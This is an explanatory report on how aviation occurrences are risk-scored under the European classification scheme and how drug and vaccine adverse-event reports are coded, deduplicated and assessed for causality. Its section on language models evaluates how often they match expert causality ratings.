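- ground damage
- collision with an obstacle in flight
- collision with terrain
- other injuries
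- security

The occurrence then gets a letter based on how many people could have died. X means more than 100, S means 20 to 100, M means 2 to 19, I means one, and E means injuries only. An occurrence with no likelihood of an accident gets an A. Some types of accident have a maximum letter, which is S for an excursion and M for ground damage. A small plane over a heavily populated area counts as more than 100 possible deaths. The near miss could have become an airborne collision involving a large airliner, so it gets an X.

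To judge how close the planes came to colliding, the analyst goes through eight barriers in order and finds the one that stopped the accident. EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme* gives the weights, and the last column shows them applied to the near miss.

| Barrier | Weight | In the near miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 | Not counted |
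| 2. Planning before the flight | 2 | Not counted |
| 3. Regulations and procedures | 3 | Not counted |
| 4. Awareness of the danger, and action | 2 | Failed |
| 5. Warning systems, and response to them | 3 | Stopped the accident |
| 6. Late recovery | 1 | Assumed to remain |
| 7. Protections, including luck | 1 | Assumed to remain |
| 8. Low energy (only for ground damage, excursions and injuries) | 1 | Not applicable |

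Barriers before the stopping barrier add nothing to the score, because they did not prevent the accident. The analyst adds the weight of the stopping barrier to the weights of any later barriers that remained, which here gives 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, then halves the sum and rounds up to get a barrier score of 3. The near miss is therefore an X3. A barrier score of 0 means that no barriers remained and the accident happened.

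Each combination has a numerical value, so analysts can add up the values of different occurrences. The table shows barrier scores from 0 to 5, and each step from 5 up to 9 divides the value by ten.

| Worst likely accident | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (over 100 deaths) | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| S (20 to 100) | 500,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 50 | 5 |
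| M (2 to 19) | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| I (one death) | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| E (injuries only) | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Values of 5,000 and above are red (high risk), those from 50 to 1,000 are yellow, and those of 10 or less are green. The X3 has a value of 1,000, so it is yellow, the same as an accident that caused only minor injuries.

Now suppose both planes were in cloud. The crews could not have seen each other in time to swerve, so the analyst may decide late recovery was not available. The sum drops to 4, the barrier score drops to 2, and the near miss becomes an X2, which is red and worth 10,000, as much as an accident that killed one person. One assumption about a barrier with the lowest weight has raised the value tenfold. In other cases the same assumption would make no difference, because sums of 3 and 4 both give a score of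 2.

If the controller had caught the wrong readback in time, awareness would have been the stopping barrier. The sum would have been 7 and the result an X4, with a score of only 100.

The scheme can identify dangerous events that ended well, such as the United crew's early descent towards Dulles in 1974. An analyst would probably conclude that only luck had prevented a collision with terrain. If the plane could carry more than 100 passengers, the event would then score X1, the highest score short of an accident.

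The totals need more caution than the individual scores because the regulation does not derive the tenfold steps from accident data, and the steps make a few red events dominate any sum. If an analyst reclassifies one occurrence from X2 to X1, the year's total rises by 90,000, the same increase as from 90 more near misses like the one in clear air.

Many organisations also score occurrences by other methods. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2082* (2021) has required authorities to review these scores and convert them to the European scheme since January 2023. The conversion can be confusing because the Risk Analysis Tool used in air traffic control produces a "severity" score that mainly reflects how well the defences held, so authorities convert it into the barrier score, not the letter. If a report lacks the aircraft's weight group or the category of occurrence, the authority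 can't convert the severity directly and has to work it out afresh. Each country's first report on how it uses the scheme was due on 31 March 2026.

### From scores to action

Analysts from EASA, the Commission and national authorities meet as the Network of Analysts, which combines data from different countries. As of 2020, it met twice a year, and six other groups, which included industry experts, covered fields such as airports, balloons and human factors. Their analyses feed into lists of safety issues called Safety Risk Portfolios. EASA draws on these for the European Plan for Aviation Safety, which sets out actions for regulators and industry.

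The near miss of 1 March could follow this route. The airline finds that its crew was tired and that the controller spoke unusually fast, so it changes its training and tells the authority. The authority confirms the X3 and sends the record to the repository. Analysts there find 60 similar misheard clearances in nine countries, many of them yellow or red, and add the problem to a portfolio. EASA then proposes new guidance on radio calls and tracks whether these events become less common.

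It is hard to judge how often reports of real occurrences lead to action. The European Commission described the process in 2020 but did not trace any single occurrence through it. NASA, by contrast, counts the replies to its alerts, which show how often someone acted.

Countries and EASA sent 291,458 records to the repository in 2019, about 800 a day, compared with just over 200,000 in 2015. By 2019 the repository held about 2.5 million records. Far fewer reports go directly to EASA. *Introduction to Occurrence Reporting* (Florian, 2024) gives a figure of 10,111 for the first ten months of 2024, or about 1,010 a month, compared with a monthly average of 724 from 2014 to 2023.

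The 2020 review found that all the national authorities had a process for analysing occurrences, but some went into much less depth than others. Authorities blamed unclear requirements and a lack of resources. Some said that collecting and coding reports left little time for analysis and follow-up. This workload is a serious drawback of compulsory reporting with many compulsory fields. The Commission's fairly mild response was that analysis would probably benefit from more effort by the countries and better technology.

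Differences in reporting between countries are also hard to interpret. Some organisations were slow to set up reporting systems, and some had no voluntary system. Most national databases mix mandatory and voluntary reports, so the Commission could not tell how fully people were meeting their legal duty to report. As with NASA's counts, a country may have more reports per flight because its pilots report a larger share of occurrences. The European Parliament and Council wrote in the regulation's preamble that nobody should use the exchanged data as a benchmark of safety performance.

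The accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the regulation took effect, and an analysis for the Commission suggested that it would otherwise have stayed level. The Commission accepts that it can't separate the effect of reporting from that of other safety measures, but concludes that the regulation probably helped, because more reports may have made people more aware of risks. Extra reports are useful only if someone analyses them, though, and some authorities told the Commission that they had little time to do so.

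## Preparing drug and vaccine reports for analysis

European aviation authorities get most of their occurrence reports from airlines and other organisations they oversee, whereas drug regulators accept reports from anyone. Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026), in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, found that consumers sent 53% of the reports with a known reporter type in the FDA's drug database, FAERS, while physicians sent 71% of those in Japan's. Before analysts can count the reports, staff have to reject unusable ones, translate the rest into standard terms and work out which ones describe the same patient.

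### Valid reports and the 15-day deadline

A valid report has four elements: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected product and an adverse event. The report doesn't need the patient's name, because an age, a sex or initials are enough to show that a particular person fell ill. If the doctor in the invented migraine case had told the manufacturer only that "some patients go yellow on your tablet", the company would have had no valid case to submit, though it should have asked for details.

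Staff then decide whether the event was serious. According to *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases*, an event is serious if the patient died, was in danger of dying, went into hospital or had to stay there longer, became disabled, or had a baby with a birth defect. Other medically important events also count. Seriousness is different from severity, so a mild allergic reaction counts if it keeps someone in hospital overnight, while an agonising headache that passes at home may not.

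In the United States, a manufacturer has 15 calendar days to report an event that is both serious and unexpected. An event is unexpected if the drug's label does not mention it, or mentions only a milder or vaguer version. For example, liver failure is unexpected if the label warns only of raised liver enzymes. If the doctor telephones the company on 3 March with all four elements, the report is due by 18 March. If the company later receives new information about the patient, such as a biopsy result, it has another 15 days to submit a follow-up report.

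In the United States, companies must report reactions that are both serious and unexpected within 15 days. Other events can wait for the company's periodic reports, which are quarterly for three years after approval and then yearly. A new warning can therefore slow later reports of the same reaction, because it is no longer unexpected. The European Union avoids this by applying the 15-day limit to all serious reactions and allowing 90 days for the rest.

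### From a patient's words to a code

FAERS, Europe's EudraVigilance and the WHO's VigiBase all code events in the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA) (*A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, 2026). MedDRA has five levels of terms. A coder picks the lowest-level term closest to the reporter's words, and the dictionary supplies the terms at the four levels above it. The table shows two ways a doctor might describe the woman's illness. ALT is an enzyme that leaks from damaged liver cells into the blood.

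| MedDRA level | Doctor writes "icterus" | Doctor writes "ALT increased" |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest level term | Icterus | ALT increased |
| Preferred term | Jaundice | Alanine aminotransferase increased |
| High level term | Cholestasis and jaundice | Liver function analyses |
| High level group term | Hepatic and hepatobiliary disorders | Hepatobiliary investigations |
| System organ class | Hepatobiliary disorders | Investigations |

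Analysts usually count preferred terms, and Panajotovikj and Mestres found 24,537 of them in use across four databases. Terms this narrow can split one medical problem into many small counts. Suppose 40 people report liver trouble on the migraine tablet, and coders give each report a single term: 9 get jaundice, 6 get cholestasis (blocked bile flow), 11 get liver injury and 14 get raised ALT. A search for the preferred term "jaundice" finds 9 cases. Searching by the high level term finds 15, and by the high level group term, 26. Searching the whole class of hepatobiliary disorders still finds only 26, because MedDRA files blood tests such as ALT under a different class.

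To find all 40, the analyst can use a Standardised MedDRA Query, a ready-made list of terms from different parts of the dictionary that relate to one medical question. Many queries have a narrow version, limited to terms that almost certainly describe the condition, and a broad version that adds vaguer ones. The broad version isn't always better, because it could include small rises in ALT, which are common and often harmless, and these could hide a real excess of jaundice. An analyst should choose the grouping before looking at the results, since trying ten groupings and keeping the most alarming one will produce many false alarms. Analysts also have to count patients rather than terms, or a woman with both "jaundice" and "liver injury" on her form will be counted twice.

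Coding habits can also create trends. In FAERS, medication errors and similar problems rose from 1.4% to 5.1% of the events reported from the Americas after 2015. Panajotovikj and Mestres suspect the share rose because people became more aware of medication errors as a category to report and code, not necessarily because they made more of them.

All this takes a lot of work. In Italy, about 320 local health bodies each have a person who must forward reports to the national network within seven days. According to *From narrative descriptions to MedDRA* (2016), the rising number of reports made manual review "difficult and often unbearable". Researchers have since tried to automate some of the coding, including with language models.

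### Why one patient becomes four reports

Suppose the woman's doctor reports her liver injury to the FDA, and she sends in her own report. The doctor also telephones the maker of her migraine tablet, which files a third report. The doctor then describes the case in a medical journal, where the maker of her paracetamol finds it and files a fourth. The FDA now has four reports of one injury, even though none of the reporters did anything wrong.

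Journal articles are an especially common source of duplicates. *BioDEX* (2023), which presents a dataset for automating this kind of reporting, explains that companies search the medical literature with deliberately broad queries because they face heavy fines for missing a case. Several companies can therefore report the same case from the same article. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* (Kiguba, Isabirye and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 66% to 87% of the literature reports in FAERS in early 2021 were duplicates. Follow-up reports also create duplicates if a company files them under a new case number.

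Estimates of the share of duplicates in whole databases vary widely. About half of the VigiBase reports from 2000 to 2010 contained enough information to check, and 2.5% of those were duplicates. The rate was 15% for Austria and 0.7% for Spain. Panajotovikj and Mestres removed 23% of the reports in FAERS, cutting the total from 26.3 million to 20.3 million. They may have removed too many, because their method treated a field that was blank on both reports as a match. Reports about two different patients who took the same drug and had the same reaction can look identical if neither report gives an age or a date.

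A few duplicates can matter a great deal when a reaction is rare. FDA researchers examined 141 reports of quinine causing a dangerous loss of blood platelets and found that 28 were duplicates. EMA's *Draft guideline on detection and management of duplicate individual cases* uses the same example. Statistical screening can flag a drug on as few as three reports, so the four reports about the woman with liver injury could be enough on their own.

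### Scoring a pair of reports

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre looks for duplicate reports in VigiBase with software called vigiMatch. VigiBase held 44 million reports in January 2026, which makes nearly a quadrillion possible pairs, so vigiMatch compares only pairs that share a drug and a broad class of event. It then scores each pair by adding points for details that agree and subtracting them for details that differ.

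In the original method, each point doubled the strength of the evidence. Two reports with exactly the same onset date got 12 points, because such a match is about 4,000 times (2¹²) as likely if the reports describe the same case as if they don't. Matches on rare details scored higher than matches on common ones, and blank fields scored zero. For example, a match on Iceland as the country scored about 18 points, while a match on the United States scored only one.

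The table applies the original method to two reports on the woman with liver injury. The points come from a model that the developers fitted to VigiBase data up to the end of 2003. The example assumes that one report in 10,000 mentions the migraine tablet, and it leaves out a correction for drugs and events that often appear together.

| Detail | Doctor's report | Manufacturer's report | Points |
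|---|---|---|---|
| Country | United States | United States | +1.0 |
| Sex | Female | Female | +0.7 |
| Age | 58 | 58 | +5.2 |
| Onset date | 1 March | 1 March | +12.0 |
| Outcome | Recovered | Recovered | +1.0 |
| Migraine tablet | Listed | Listed | +13.0 |
| Paracetamol | Listed | Not listed | −2.3 |
| Jaundice | Listed | Not listed | −0.7 |
| Liver injury | Not listed | Listed | −0.7 |
| **Total** | | | **29.2** |

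The threshold was 37.5, so the software would have missed this duplicate. The result could have been different if the manufacturer's coder had also chosen "jaundice" instead of "liver injury". If one report in 500 mentions jaundice, that match is worth about 7.5 points, which would raise the total to about 38 and lead the software to flag the pair. Whether the software detects a duplicate can therefore depend on which of two reasonable terms a coder chooses.

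Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the software in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*. The new version learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each kind of evidence. It also extracts dates from the narratives and measures how rare a drug or event is within the reporting country rather than worldwide. A doctor checked 100 flagged pairs from each model to measure precision, the share of flagged pairs that are duplicates. The team measured recall, the share of duplicates that the software finds, using duplicates that regulators and the Uppsala centre had already identified.

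| Measure | Older version, drugs | New version, drugs | New version, vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 41% | 54% | 92% |
| Recall, by test set | 24–53% | 40–86% | 80–85% |

Nearly half the drug pairs that the new version flags are therefore still false alarms. With only 100 pairs per model, chance could explain part of the rise from 41% to 54%. The highest recall figures may also overstate how well the new version finds duplicates in VigiBase. Three of the test sets consisted largely of reports that carried each other's case numbers, which the new version uses to detect duplicates, but few duplicates in VigiBase have these cross-references.

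The new version's improvement was clearest in countries whose reports differ from the global average. In one African country with 19,042 reports, the older version would have deleted 5,679 (30%) as duplicates. The doctor checked 15 of its flagged pairs, and none was a real duplicate. The new version would have deleted 286 reports, and 6 of the 15 pairs checked were real duplicates. Duplicates can exaggerate a danger, but deleting reports about different patients can hide one.

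Mass campaigns are hard for any such method. If a health service vaccinates hundreds of children of the same age on one day and twenty of them get a fever, the twenty reports will look like duplicates. Barrett and colleagues left out COVID-19 vaccine reports, so the 92% may not apply to those. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Deduplication through vigiMatch* also urges care with reports from drug campaigns, such as tuberculosis treatment programmes.

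### How complete the reports are

When vigiMatch finds a group of suspected duplicates, it keeps the most complete report. The centre measures completeness with a score called vigiGrade, which checks ten fields. A report starts at 1 and loses a share of its score for each missing field, as *Comparison of the Completeness of Spontaneously Reported Adverse Drug Reactions* sets out:

- 50% for the time between starting the drug and the reaction
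- 30% each for age, sex, outcome and the reason for treatment
- 10% each for the other fields, which *Factors associated with the completeness of information provided* lists as the type of report, the country, the kind of reporter, the dose and the narrative

The reductions multiply, so a report with none of the ten fields scores 0.07. If the doctor's form lacks only the dose, it scores 0.9. If the manufacturer's report lacks the dose and the time to the reaction, it scores 0.45, so vigiMatch would keep the doctor's form.

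A report counts as well documented if it scores above 0.8. This is a strict test, since omitting the patient's age alone lowers the score to 0.7. A report can pass with two of the minor fields missing (0.81) but not three (0.73).

*The completeness of adverse drug reaction reports in South Africa* cites a study in which only 13% of 3.3 million VigiBase reports from 2007 to 2012 were well documented. The paper itself put the figure for South Africa at 11.3% in 2017. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that the median completeness score rose slightly, from 0.32 before 2015 to 0.35 afterwards. Three-quarters of the reports from 2025 scored 0.62 or less, so well-documented reports are still a minority.

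A completed field can also be useless. The share of FAERS reports that filled in the reason for treatment rose from 68% before 2015 to 91% afterwards. But among those reports, the share that listed "product used for unknown indication" rose from 16% to 34%. The share of all reports that gave an actual reason therefore rose only slightly, from about 58% to 60%.

### What the regulators publish

The databases also overlap, because national regulators forward their reports to the WHO. More than half of the deduplicated reports in FAERS are also in VigiBase, so a researcher who finds the same pattern in both has not necessarily confirmed it.

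EudraVigilance, unlike FAERS and the US vaccine database VAERS, also collects reports of suspected serious and unexpected reactions from clinical trials. EMA expects national authorities, companies and trial sponsors to check for duplicates when handling their own cases. They are better placed to do this than the Uppsala centre, which often receives reports without the details needed to tell whether two reports describe the same case.

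Access to the narratives also differs. The public VAERS files include them, with identifying details removed. According to *Vigi4Eudra-score*, authorised users of EudraVigilance can export reports as a table, but only with the first 3,000 characters of each narrative. The public has much less access to EudraVigilance data.

In August 2025 the FDA began publishing FAERS data daily instead of quarterly (HealthDay, *FDA Now Providing Daily Updates on Adverse Events*, 2025). The change did not cover vaccines or devices, but the FDA extended rapid publication to vaccine reports in March 2026 with its merged system, AEMS. The seven older databases cost about $37 million a year to run, and the FDA expects to save about $120 million over five years.

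Faster publication helps people watching a new drug, but it doesn't make the reports more complete. Outsiders may even see more cases before follow-up information arrives or anyone has spotted the duplicates. A bigger limitation of the 2025 change, according to TechTarget's *FDA begins publishing daily adverse drug reports for drugs biologics*, was that researchers still had to file freedom-of-information requests to get the narratives. They might learn from the public data that a 58-year-old woman took a migraine tablet and developed jaundice, but not that she had been taking large doses of paracetamol for weeks beforehand.

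## Judging whether the product caused the event

Either the migraine tablet or the paracetamol could have injured the woman's liver. An analyst judging how likely it is that the tablet caused the injury usually has only the report to work from. A 2008 review counted 34 published methods for making such judgements, but most of them use much the same evidence.

### The evidence in a report

Analysts start with timing. The event has to begin after the first dose, and the delay has to fit the illness. A nine-day delay is plausible for liver injury but far too long for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that usually starts within minutes or hours.

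They then look at what happened when the patient stopped taking the drug, which they call dechallenge. The woman recovered, which suggests the tablet was the cause. But many illnesses clear up on their own, and if she also stopped taking paracetamol that day, her recovery implicates both drugs equally.

Rechallenge means taking the drug again. If the illness returns, coincidence becomes a much weaker explanation, because the coincidence would have to happen twice. But a doctor can rarely justify risking a second liver injury. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a positive rechallenge in only 6,228 of the 1,484,350 cases in the FDA's drug database for 2024, or 0.4%. Engineers can often replay an AI incident without hurting anyone.

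Ruling out other causes is often the hardest part. Viral hepatitis, alcohol and gallstones can all cause jaundice, for example. If the report doesn't mention hepatitis, the analyst can't tell whether the patient tested negative or nobody ran the test.

The case against a drug is also stronger if the symptoms get worse at a higher dose, or if the event follows from what the drug does, as when a blood-pressure tablet makes someone faint. Neither sign helps much with the rare liver injuries that occur at normal doses.

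### The WHO-UMC categories

One of the most widely used methods comes from WHO-UMC, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in its role as the WHO's centre for drug safety. It has six categories. Four of them form a scale:

| Category | Timing | Other diseases or drugs | After stopping the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible, and supports the case against the drug | Cannot explain the event | Plausible response |
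| Probable | Reasonable | Unlikely to explain it | Reasonable response |
| Possible | Reasonable | Could also explain it | May be unknown or unclear |
| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable | Offer a plausible explanation | Not a criterion |

The other two are for reports that analysts can't place on the scale. A report is "conditional" while they wait for more data, and "unassessable" if the information is inadequate or contradictory and nobody can add to it.

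"Certain" also requires that the event be a specific, objective disorder or a recognised effect of the drug, and that there be a satisfactory rechallenge unless the evidence is already convincing. Anaphylaxis straight after a dose of penicillin can qualify without a rechallenge, but a vague complaint such as tiredness can't qualify even if it returns every time the patient takes the drug.

Analysts usually start with "probable" or "possible", compare the report with the criteria for that category, and move up or down a category if the report doesn't fit. The woman's case doesn't meet the criteria for "probable" because paracetamol could explain her jaundice, so it drops to "possible". The method depends heavily on words such as "reasonable" and "plausible", and WHO-UMC accepts that two people may interpret them differently.

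### The Naranjo scale

In 1981, Naranjo and colleagues at the University of Toronto tried to reduce this freedom with ten questions, giving each answer a fixed number of points. Suppose a man starts taking a blood-pressure tablet and has violent nightmares from the third night. He stops taking it, and the nightmares end within a week. Two published reports describe the same reaction in detail. His doctor reviews his other medicines, his drinking and his general health, and finds no other explanation.

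The points in the table come from LiverTox, a reference work on drug-induced liver injury from the US National Institutes of Health.

| Question | Yes | No | Don't know | Nightmares case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 2. Did the event appear after the drug was given? | +2 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or took an antidote? | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
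| 4. Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Could another cause alone explain it? | −1 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| 6. Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Did blood or other fluids contain a toxic level of the drug? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Did it vary in severity with the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
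| 10. Is there objective evidence of the event? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **6** |

A score of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". The man's nightmares therefore count as a "probable" reaction.

If the doctor had never looked for other causes, the answer to question 5 would be "don't know". The score would fall to 4 and the category to "possible", though nothing about the man or the tablet had changed. If the man instead restarted the tablet and the nightmares came back, the score would rise to 8, which is still only "probable".

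The woman with jaundice scores 3 on her doctor's form: two points for timing, one for recovery and one for her blood tests, minus one for the paracetamol. The manufacturer's report on her omitted the paracetamol. An analyst who had only that report and assumed there was no other cause would score the case 6, or "probable". A more careful analyst would answer "don't know" to the question about other causes and score the case 4.

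When several drugs are suspected, LiverTox advises scoring each one and treating the drug with the highest score as the cause. If the woman stopped both drugs together, paracetamol scores 4 even when the tablet is counted as another possible cause. This is one point more than the tablet scores, and only because doctors already know that paracetamol can injure the liver. Question 1 therefore puts newly discovered reactions at a disadvantage, although regulators most need to find those. The WHO-UMC method gives earlier knowledge less weight for this reason.

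Question 2 is also crude, because an event nine months after the first dose gets the same two points as one after nine days. Many reports don't even include the dates. In *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026) had experts score 723 reports from the FDA's database. The experts gave no points for timing in 99% of them, because the treatment dates were missing. Without dates, or any record of what happened when the patient stopped or restarted the drug, most reports can get points only on questions 1, 5 and 10. Those add up to 4 at most, so even a report of a real reaction can't be rated higher than "possible". However, the experts worked from the database's coded fields, and an FDA reviewer with the full narrative may know more.

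### Tools for livers and vaccines

The Naranjo scale is a poor fit for liver injury because it has no points for how quickly the liver recovers and no list of diseases to exclude. Specialists therefore often use RUCAM, which awards points for clinical signs, blood chemistry, antibody tests and scans (LiverTox, *Roussel Uclaf Causality Assessment Method (RUCAM) in Drug Induced Liver Injury*, 2019). A total above 8 makes the drug a "highly probable" cause, and a total of 0 or less rules it out.

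RUCAM needs information that many reports lack. *Vaccine-Related Autoimmune Hepatitis*, a review of 51 published cases, rated RUCAM as the better tool but used the Naranjo scale because many of the case reports left out repeat enzyme tests or the laboratory's normal range.

Dechallenge is usually impossible with vaccines because a vaccine can't be withdrawn once it is in the body, so the WHO has a separate procedure for them, which Tozzi et al. (2013) describe. If a man has a stroke the day after a vaccination, the assessor first confirms the diagnosis and that the vaccination came before the stroke. A checklist then covers other causes, known links between the vaccine and strokes, whether the stroke fell within the period of increased risk, and any strong evidence against a link. The assessor uses the answers to follow a decision tree to one of four results: consistent with a causal link,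 inconsistent with one, indeterminate or unclassifiable. If tests show that an untreated irregular heartbeat caused the stroke, the case is inconsistent. If tests find no other cause and research hasn't settled whether the vaccine can cause strokes, the case is indeterminate.

### Bayesian methods

Bayesian methods produce a probability instead of a category. The analyst starts with the odds that the drug was responsible, setting aside the details of the case, then multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each new fact. The ratio is how much more likely that fact would be if the drug had caused the event than if something else had.

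Suppose that among migraine patients with new liver injury who take both drugs, the tablet caused one case for every four with another cause, so the starting odds are 1:4. If jaundice on day nine is three times as likely when the tablet is the cause, the odds become 3:4. If the woman recovered after stopping the tablet while still taking paracetamol, that might be four times as likely if the tablet was the cause, which would raise the odds to 3:1, or a 75% probability. If she stopped both drugs together, her recovery doesn't help distinguish between them, so the odds stay at 3:4, or 43%.

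The Naranjo scale gives one point for her recovery either way, so the Bayesian method makes better use of what the analyst knows. But someone has to supply the numbers, and for a new drug most of them will be guesses. Multiplying the ratios can also count the same evidence twice if two of the facts are related.

### How far assessors agree

Two assessors who put most cases in the same category will often agree by chance. If each calls 90% of cases "possible" and the rest "probable", they will match on 82% of cases by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers therefore use kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If those two assessors matched on 85% of cases, their kappa would be 0.17, or (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82).

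| Assessors and cases | Method | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Three authors of the Naranjo scale, 63 cases | Naranjo | 0.64–0.71 |
| Two reviewers, 225 suspected liver injuries | Naranjo | 0.17 |
| The same reviewers and cases | RUCAM | 0.71 |
| Seven investigators, 37 published cases | Liverpool tool | 0.43 |
| Three experts, 337 drug-event pairs | WHO-UMC | 0.76 |
| Five senior experts, 31 drug-event pairs | Expert judgement | 0.05 |

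The first three rows come from LiverTox. The comparison on 225 liver cases is the most informative because the same reviewers judged the same patients with both methods. They agreed with each other in 72% of cases with RUCAM and 45% with Naranjo. The Naranjo scale detected only 54% of the cases that counted as drug-induced, and 71% of the cases it classified as not drug-induced were drug-induced.

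The other rows involve different cases, so their kappas aren't directly comparable. Practice seems to improve agreement, though. In the study by Ha and colleagues, the three experts who reached 0.76 had first missed their own target in a pilot of 46 assessments. They discussed their disagreements and reached 0.64 on a second set before starting the main study. Their cases also had complete treatment dates, which most analysts can't count on.

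The five senior experts in the 2007 study that Heckmann and colleagues cite agreed little more than would be expected by chance. They also hardly agreed on whether something other than a drug could explain the event (kappa 0.12). LiverTox reports that the formal scales perform reasonably well against the "gold standard" of expert opinion, but expert opinion can't be used to decide which scale is right when experts disagree this much.

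The choice of method can also change the answer. Varallo, Planeta and colleagues (2017), in *Imputation of adverse drug reactions*, note that results vary between algorithms even though most share the same basic features. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, for example, seven investigators used the Liverpool tool on 37 published cases, and 21% of their ratings were "definite". The doctors who published the cases had used the Naranjo scale and rated only 8% of them "definite".

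### Tests of language models

Experts can't assess millions of reports one at a time, so researchers have begun to test whether language models can. In an early test in 2025, GPT-3.5 matched experts on only 34% of 150 reports about COVID-19 vaccines. In *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment*, Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues (2026) then tried small models trained on medical text. The best model matched experts on 63% of 150 reports with the Naranjo scale, but on only 23% with the WHO's vaccine procedure. The lower score may partly reflect the choice of reports, since 140 of them were about drugs other than vaccines. When facts were missing, the experts often answered "unknown", while the models tended to give a confident answer.

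Three later tests used larger models. Heckmann and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on the Naranjo scale, and Ha and colleagues tested four OpenAI and Google models on the WHO-UMC categories. Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026) divided the Naranjo questions among four AI agents in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*. The last column of the table, calculated from the experts' ratings, shows how often a program would match the experts if it always gave the same answer.

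| Test | Match with experts on the final category | Match from always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Heckmann and colleagues, GPT-5.2, 100 reports | 45% | 65% |
| Ha and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash (best of four), 337 pairs | 80% | 61% |
| Lopez and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, 1,562 pairs | 79% | 56% |

GPT-5.2 did worse than a program that always answered "possible". One reason is that when a report had no dates, the model often inferred a plausible sequence from the context and gave two points for timing. The researchers raised the match with experts to 72% by adjusting the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, separately for each case. But they chose the temperatures by comparing the model's answers with the experts'. An analyst with a new report doesn't have an expert's answer to use, so the 72% is weak evidence of how the model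 would perform in practice.

The 79% agreement for the four agents should also be interpreted with caution. The agents summarized the evidence, and a junior assessor turned the summaries into scores. A junior assessor also drafted the expert scores, so if this was the same person, some of the agreement may reflect one person's habits. A single report supplied 371 of the 1,562 pairs. On five of the ten questions, every score from both sides was zero, which shows only that the reports had no relevant information. The hardest question was again whether there was another cause, with a kappa of 0.27.

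The Gemini result is stronger evidence because three experts had set the standard independently. But the model recognised only 28% of the cases the experts called "possible", compared with 91% of the "unlikely" ones. Ha and colleagues suggest using models for a first sort and having experts review whatever the model labels "possible". That would miss most of the difficult cases, since the model labelled 41% of the experts' "possible" cases "unlikely" and 32% "probable". It would be safer to also send experts a sample from the other categories. Newer models may do better, but they can't recover dates that were never recorded.

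### One case or a series

Some specialists doubt that scoring each case adds much once a regulator has a series of well-documented cases. According to WHO-UMC, formal assessment reduces disagreement and helps train assessors, but it cannot prove a link between the product and the event or accurately measure how likely one is.

Suppose FDA reviewers read forty reports of liver injury on the migraine tablet. They set aside 25 because the patient had another obvious cause or the report contained too little information. In 13 of the remaining 15, jaundice began between the fifth and fourteenth day. One patient restarted the tablet and fell ill again within two days. If the reviewers scored each case separately, they would rate most of the 15 "possible" or "probable". The similar delays are evidence too, but they don't appear in any one patient's score, and several "possible" scores can't be added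 up to make a "probable" one.

But the reviewers judged cause in every patient when they chose those 15. The five senior experts, whose agreement had a kappa of only 0.05, might each have chosen a very different group. Written criteria make the selection easier to check, so formal assessment is probably most useful for sorting many reports and least useful when a reviewer is reading a few detailed cases closely.

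The FDA's 2005 guidance asked companies to examine a series of cases for features such as plausible timing, recovery after stopping the drug and the absence of other explanations, but recommended no particular set of causality categories. The public FAERS data contain no official verdict on causality in individual cases, as Ha and colleagues point out. European regulators treat every spontaneous report as a suspected reaction unless the person who sent it rules out the drug as the cause, so a company can't keep a doctor's report out of EudraVigilance by scoring it "unlikely".

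Neither scoring reports nor reading them as a series can rule out a cause that all the patients share. People with migraine take a lot of painkillers, and reports often leave out medicines bought without a prescription. All 15 patients might have been taking paracetamol. To rule out paracetamol as the cause, the reviewers would have to compare these patients with migraine patients who took paracetamol but not the tablet.

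## Finding drug-event pairs reported more often than expected

A reporting database can't supply that comparison because it has no records of people who took a drug and stayed well. It does allow a cruder comparison, called disproportionality analysis, which software can repeat for every drug-event pair.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose a database holds 100,000 reports. Of these, 1,000 list a new antibiotic as the suspected drug, 220 mention hearing loss, and 20 do both.

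| | Hearing loss | Other events only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New antibiotic | 20 (a) | 980 (b) | 1,000 |
| Other drugs | 200 (c) | 98,800 (d) | 99,000 |
| Total | 220 | 99,780 | 100,000 |

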